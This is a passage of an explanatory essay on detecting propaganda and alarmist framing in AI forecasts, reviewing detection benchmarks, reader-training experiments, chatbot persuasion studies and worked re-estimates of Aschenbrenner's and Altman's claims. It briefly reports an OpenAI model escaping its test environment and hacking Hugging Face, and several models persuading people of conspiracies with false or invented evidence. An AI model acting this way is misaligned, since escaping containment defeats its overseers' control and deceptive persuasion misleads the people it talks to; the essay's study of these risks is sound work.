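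Da San Martino and colleagues chose techniques that coders could judge from the article itself. They left out card stacking, in which a writer presents only the favorable evidence, because detecting it would require comparing several sources. But identifying some of the techniques they included still depends on facts outside the text. One of their examples of minimization is Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low," which is minimization only if the risk was higher. An example of name calling is the World Health Organization's description of the virus, which later killed millions of people, as "Public Enemy Number 1." Both lines count as propaganda techniques, and the coding doesn't show that the alarming one was closer to the truth.

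### What detection software can do

The 2020 project was also a contest for computer programs, and 44 teams submitted results. Researchers score such programs with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the program's flags that match the coders' marks, and recall is the share of the coders' marks that the program finds.

The best program scored about 52 out of 100 at finding the passages, although the organizers later found a bug in their scoring software. In a separate task, programs had to name the technique used in passages that coders had already marked. The winner scored 62 overall, with 77 for loaded language, 45 for appeals to fear and 34 for exaggeration. Loaded language was by far the most common technique, so programs had more examples to learn from. Exaggeration may also be harder because recognizing it requires factual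 knowledge.

Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, tested language models on the same articles. The best, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, scored 64. They call this a new record, but they had changed the task. Their models had to list the techniques that appeared anywhere in an article, without finding or labeling particular passages. If most articles contain some loaded language, a model that always reports it will do well on that technique.

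Gemini Flash 2.5 found 78 percent of the techniques the coders had found, but 46 percent of the techniques it reported weren't on the coders' list. When Creanga and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it listed, the share of the coders' techniques it found rose from 71 to 95 percent, but the share of its reported techniques that were on the coders' list fell from 54 to 37 percent. A reader who asks a chatbot to list and explain the manipulative techniques in a forecast should therefore expect a long list that includes many items trained coders would reject.

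The task is still hard for newer models without special training. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if short English news texts contained any propaganda technique. GPT-5 scored 66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67, while random guessing would score 47. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored about 74. When trained models had to mark the exact words and name the technique, they scored only about 25. Programs do better when each looks for a single technique. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports an average score of 82 for six programs trained to do this.

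These scores measure agreement with human coders, who often disagree with each other. A program could therefore lose points for a reasonable answer or gain them by copying the coders' habits.

### Comparing a claim with its own evidence

Framing is sensational only if it goes beyond the evidence, so a good detector would compare the two. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) compared the main claim in a press release with the main claim in the abstract of the scientific paper it described. Experts had graded the strength of each claim, and the researchers sorted the grades into four levels: no relationship, a correlation, a possible cause and a definite cause. If the claim in the abstract is that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes and the claim in the press release is that coffee prevents strokes, the release counts as exaggerated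 because it turns a correlation into a definite cause.

Of 663 press releases compared with the findings they described, 144 exaggerated the finding, 113 played it down and 406 matched it. Software had trouble telling these three groups apart. Among methods that directly compared each press release with the finding, the best scored 47 out of 100 after training on a few hundred labeled examples.

An abstract can also claim more than its paper supports. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares claims in the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers with the evidence in the rest of each paper. Eight language models scored more than 10,000 claims from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), sometimes using the reviewers' comments on the paper. Two people with advanced training in computer science then rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the models was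 0.62 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, which is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small test.

This method comes closest to measuring sensational framing itself, and it could be adapted to AI forecasts that publish their reasoning. A program could compare each event in *AI 2027* with the team's supplements and flag events that the supplements don't support. It would still have missed the most serious problem critics found, because the story's dates fitted the timeline model well enough. The fault was in the model itself, and someone had to read the code to find it.

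### Alarmist words in AI news

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, examined nearly 70,000 headlines about AI and concluded that alarmist language in the news contributes to a fear of AI out of proportion to what AI can do. In an earlier version of the Rutgers University study, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), people read 12,000 of the headlines and judged 1,284 (10.7 percent) to be fear-inducing.

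The preprint doesn't report how well the labelers agreed, and they seem to have judged the news as much as the wording. For example, they labeled as fearful a headline about OpenAI's aim of using Microsoft's money to build AI as smart as humans. The headline contains no alarming words, though the news itself may be alarming. The preprint's list of phrases that promote fear includes "AI safety," "AI ethics" and "responsible AI," which many cautious and even cheerful articles use. Two of the three word-scoring programs used in the preprint gave the average headline a slightly positive score.

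The Rutgers team also trained programs to find fearful headlines. The most accurate were right about 83 percent of the time on a test in which half of the headlines were fearful. By the study's count, only about one in nine headlines in ordinary AI news is fearful. One of these programs caught 84 percent of the fearful headlines and wrongly flagged 18 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 ordinary headlines, it would correctly flag about 90 and wrongly flag about 162, so nearly two-thirds of the headlines it flagged would not be fearful.

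The researchers left separating justified fears from hyped ones to future work, so their counts can't show that the fear in the news is disproportionate. A fear detector could flag a truthful headline about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and it could also flag an invented headline with the same wording.

### Better judgment or just more doubt?

Several teams have tried to teach readers to resist manipulation. To judge whether a lesson works, researchers need to test it on both true and false material. Suppose people see ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before a lesson they believe seven of the true headlines and four of the false ones, and afterwards they believe five and two. They still believe three more true headlines than false ones, so the lesson has made them more skeptical without improving their discernment, or ability to tell true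 from false.

Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched a video became better at telling manipulative social media posts from neutral ones. The researchers also ran videos as YouTube advertisements, and viewers recognized a technique about 5 percent more often in a later test question.

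Recognizing manipulative posts is a different skill from telling true claims from false ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested both skills with true and false headlines, some of which were emotionally manipulative. In five studies with 7,286 people, a lesson on emotional manipulation helped participants notice it but didn't help them tell which headlines were true. The lesson helped with that only when the researchers also drew participants' attention to accuracy, and then mainly because participants believed more of the true headlines.

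This result is relevant to dramatic AI forecasts because the researchers varied tone and truth separately. It suggests that learning to spot Shumer's urgency or Aschenbrenner's talk of war will not by itself make readers better at judging when AI will be able to do office work.

There is better evidence for taking time to think. Bence Bago, David Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked people to judge headlines quickly while remembering a pattern, then let them reconsider without a time limit. Across experiments with 1,635 people, extra thought reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. Cameron Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked some of their 3,884 participants to rely on emotion, asked others to rely on reason, and gave the rest neither instruction. Relying on emotion increased belief in false headlines.

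Thinking longer may help less with a forecast than with a false headline. People who pause over a false headline can often remember something that contradicts it, such as who won an election. Readers can't check a forecast about 2030 against memory, so they can only think of reasons for and against it, and they may know too little about computing power or algorithms to come up with good ones.

Readers can also leave the text and find out what others say about its source. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found that professional fact-checkers do this almost at once, while historians and university students tended to stay on an unfamiliar website and judge it by its appearance. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) later taught the fact-checkers' method to high school students in six lessons. In a study of 499 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those who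 had their usual classes.

Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned unreliable sites. For *Situational Awareness*, a search for the author's name would quickly lead to his hedge fund and to published criticism, but a search for a term he popularized, such as "unhobbling," might mostly find people who already agree with him.

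These experiments used headlines, posts and websites, not forecasts about AI. The researchers could measure discernment because they already knew each item's accuracy or purpose.

### Asking a chatbot for help

Readers can also ask an AI system to check a forecast. Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, or what look like facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Neither telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them nor halving the length of its answers made a detectable difference.

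Most of the effect also remained without a conversation. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat.

The same ability can mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In their first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People thought the arguments for the theory were stronger and more informative, although about a quarter of the AI's checkable claims in those conversations were false.

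Some remedies worked. After a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In another experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguments against conspiracies stayed about as effective. The instruction therefore favored accurate beliefs, which a general increase in doubt would not have done.

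Even under that instruction, the AI could persuade some people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A forecaster can do the same by writing an essay in which every growth rate is correct but the reasons growth might slow are missing. Checking only the facts in the text won't reveal the omission, and neither will software that looks for loaded words.

Models also differ in how they respond when told to argue for a conspiracy. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for the conspiracy and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell.

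A warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political subject with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that people can instruct AI to persuade and that its answers may favor one side. The notice cut the change in their views by about 48 percent without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally.

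The experiments can't establish whether this is better judgment. The AI always tried to persuade people, and the topics usually had reasonable arguments on both sides. People may have become more resistant to good evidence as well as bad. Orchinik and Rand say the effect on useful persuasion still needs study.

In *Just the Facts*, some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief in a conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9. Perhaps a warning makes people resist opinions more than facts. But the two studies used different warnings and subjects, and the conspiracy experiment could reliably detect the warning's effect only if it cut the usual drop by more than half. Neither study tested forecasts about AI, which mix facts with opinions about what will follow from them.

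### A worked example from *Situational Awareness*

A reader can combine several of these ideas by writing down an initial estimate, separating the claims, putting them in plain words, adding a date and a test to each, looking for outside evidence, and then estimating again. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

In the introduction to his essay, for example, Aschenbrenner predicts that machines "will outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 and "will be smarter than you or I" by the end of the decade. Along the way, he writes, "national security forces not seen in half a century will be unleashed." He ends the passage with two alternatives, an all-out race with the Chinese Communist Party or an all-out war.

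It contains at least four claims, which the table puts in plainer words. The date for the government project comes from later in the essay.

| Aschenbrenner's wording | Plain claim | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| "outpace many college graduates" | By the end of 2026, AI does better than many graduates at common office and study tasks | Experts compare work by AI and graduates without knowing who did it |
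| "smarter than you or I" | By the end of 2030, AI does nearly all mental work at least as well as a typical professional | The same comparison in 20 occupations, including projects with unclear instructions |
| "national security forces … unleashed" | By the end of 2028, the US government starts its own AGI project | A law, a budget or an official announcement |
| All-out race or all-out war | The United States and China either compete without limits or fight | A war would be obvious, but an "all-out race" has no clear threshold |

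Software would probably flag "unleashed" and "all-out war," but it could easily miss "smarter than you or I," the passage's boldest claim about technology, because it uses the plainest words. The last claim also leaves out possibilities, such as a treaty or a large American lead, that a reader might not think of until the dramatic wording is removed.

The plain version should be as strong as the original forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote "will," so changing it to "may" would turn a prediction made with near certainty into one that could hardly be proved wrong. A chatbot can do the rewriting, but the reader should check that it hasn't weakened the claim. The reader also has to settle details that Aschenbrenner left open. "The end of the decade" could mean the end of 2029 or 2030, and the later date is more generous to him. "Smarter" could be tested in many ways, and the answer could depend on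 the test.

To judge the claim about 2030, the reader next needs evidence that doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner. The growth rates he relied on have continued so far. Models do well on professional tasks with clear instructions, but they are still weaker at work that calls for judgment, such as designing AI evaluations for METR. A reader who uses a chatbot to find more evidence should ask for the best on each side and open the sources, since a chatbot can argue persuasively for either.

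To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reader gave the claim about 2030 a 30 percent chance before opening the essay and a 50 percent chance after reading the passage. The passage contains no data, so the extra 20 points came from Aschenbrenner's confidence, his experience at OpenAI or the excitement of the story. The reader should go back to 30 percent, because they are about to examine much of the evidence behind that confidence directly and would otherwise count it twice.

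If the reader decides that the outside evidence is twice as likely if the claim comes true as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 2), the estimate rises from 30 to 46 percent. This is close to the 50 percent the reader reached from the passage alone, but the reader can now say what would change it. For example, it should rise if models began designing evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use. The reader would have to repeat this for the other claims, and the chance that all four come true is lower still, as with the steps of a scenario.

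### The same procedure for a soothing forecast

Altman's *The Intelligence Age* offers a calmer prediction. He expects AI to change labor markets significantly, but writes that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think" and that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do." He adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. A detector of alarmist language might flag the word "fear" but would find nothing else here.

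Altman makes separate claims about how fast jobs will change, whether people will have something to do, and whether later generations will miss the old jobs. People can have something to do without having paid work. His lamplighter remark is about people who never held that job. A worker worried about AI would learn more from what happened to the lamplighters themselves, including whether they found other jobs and what those jobs paid.

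The claim about speed has no date, and "than most people think" is hard to check without a record of what people thought. Menon and Zhang's March 2024 survey, which asked Americans when they expected job losses, could supply part of that record. A simpler test would use official employment figures to check whether the occupations that have lost more than a fifth of their jobs by the end of 2029 employed no more than a tenth of American workers in 2024. This would test job losses rather than changes in what people do at work, so a reader who cares about those changes would need another test.

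The evidence so far is mixed. Programming has changed very quickly at AI companies, but this doesn't show that programmers lost their jobs. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists despite Hinton's prediction. Altman's opinion adds little to this evidence, and his company benefits if people aren't afraid of its products.

Suppose a reader gave the employment test a 60 percent chance of being met before reading Altman, and 75 percent afterwards. Altman offered reassurance but no figures, so the reader should return to 60 percent and then consider the evidence. If the evidence on programmers and radiologists roughly balances out, the estimate stays at 60 percent.
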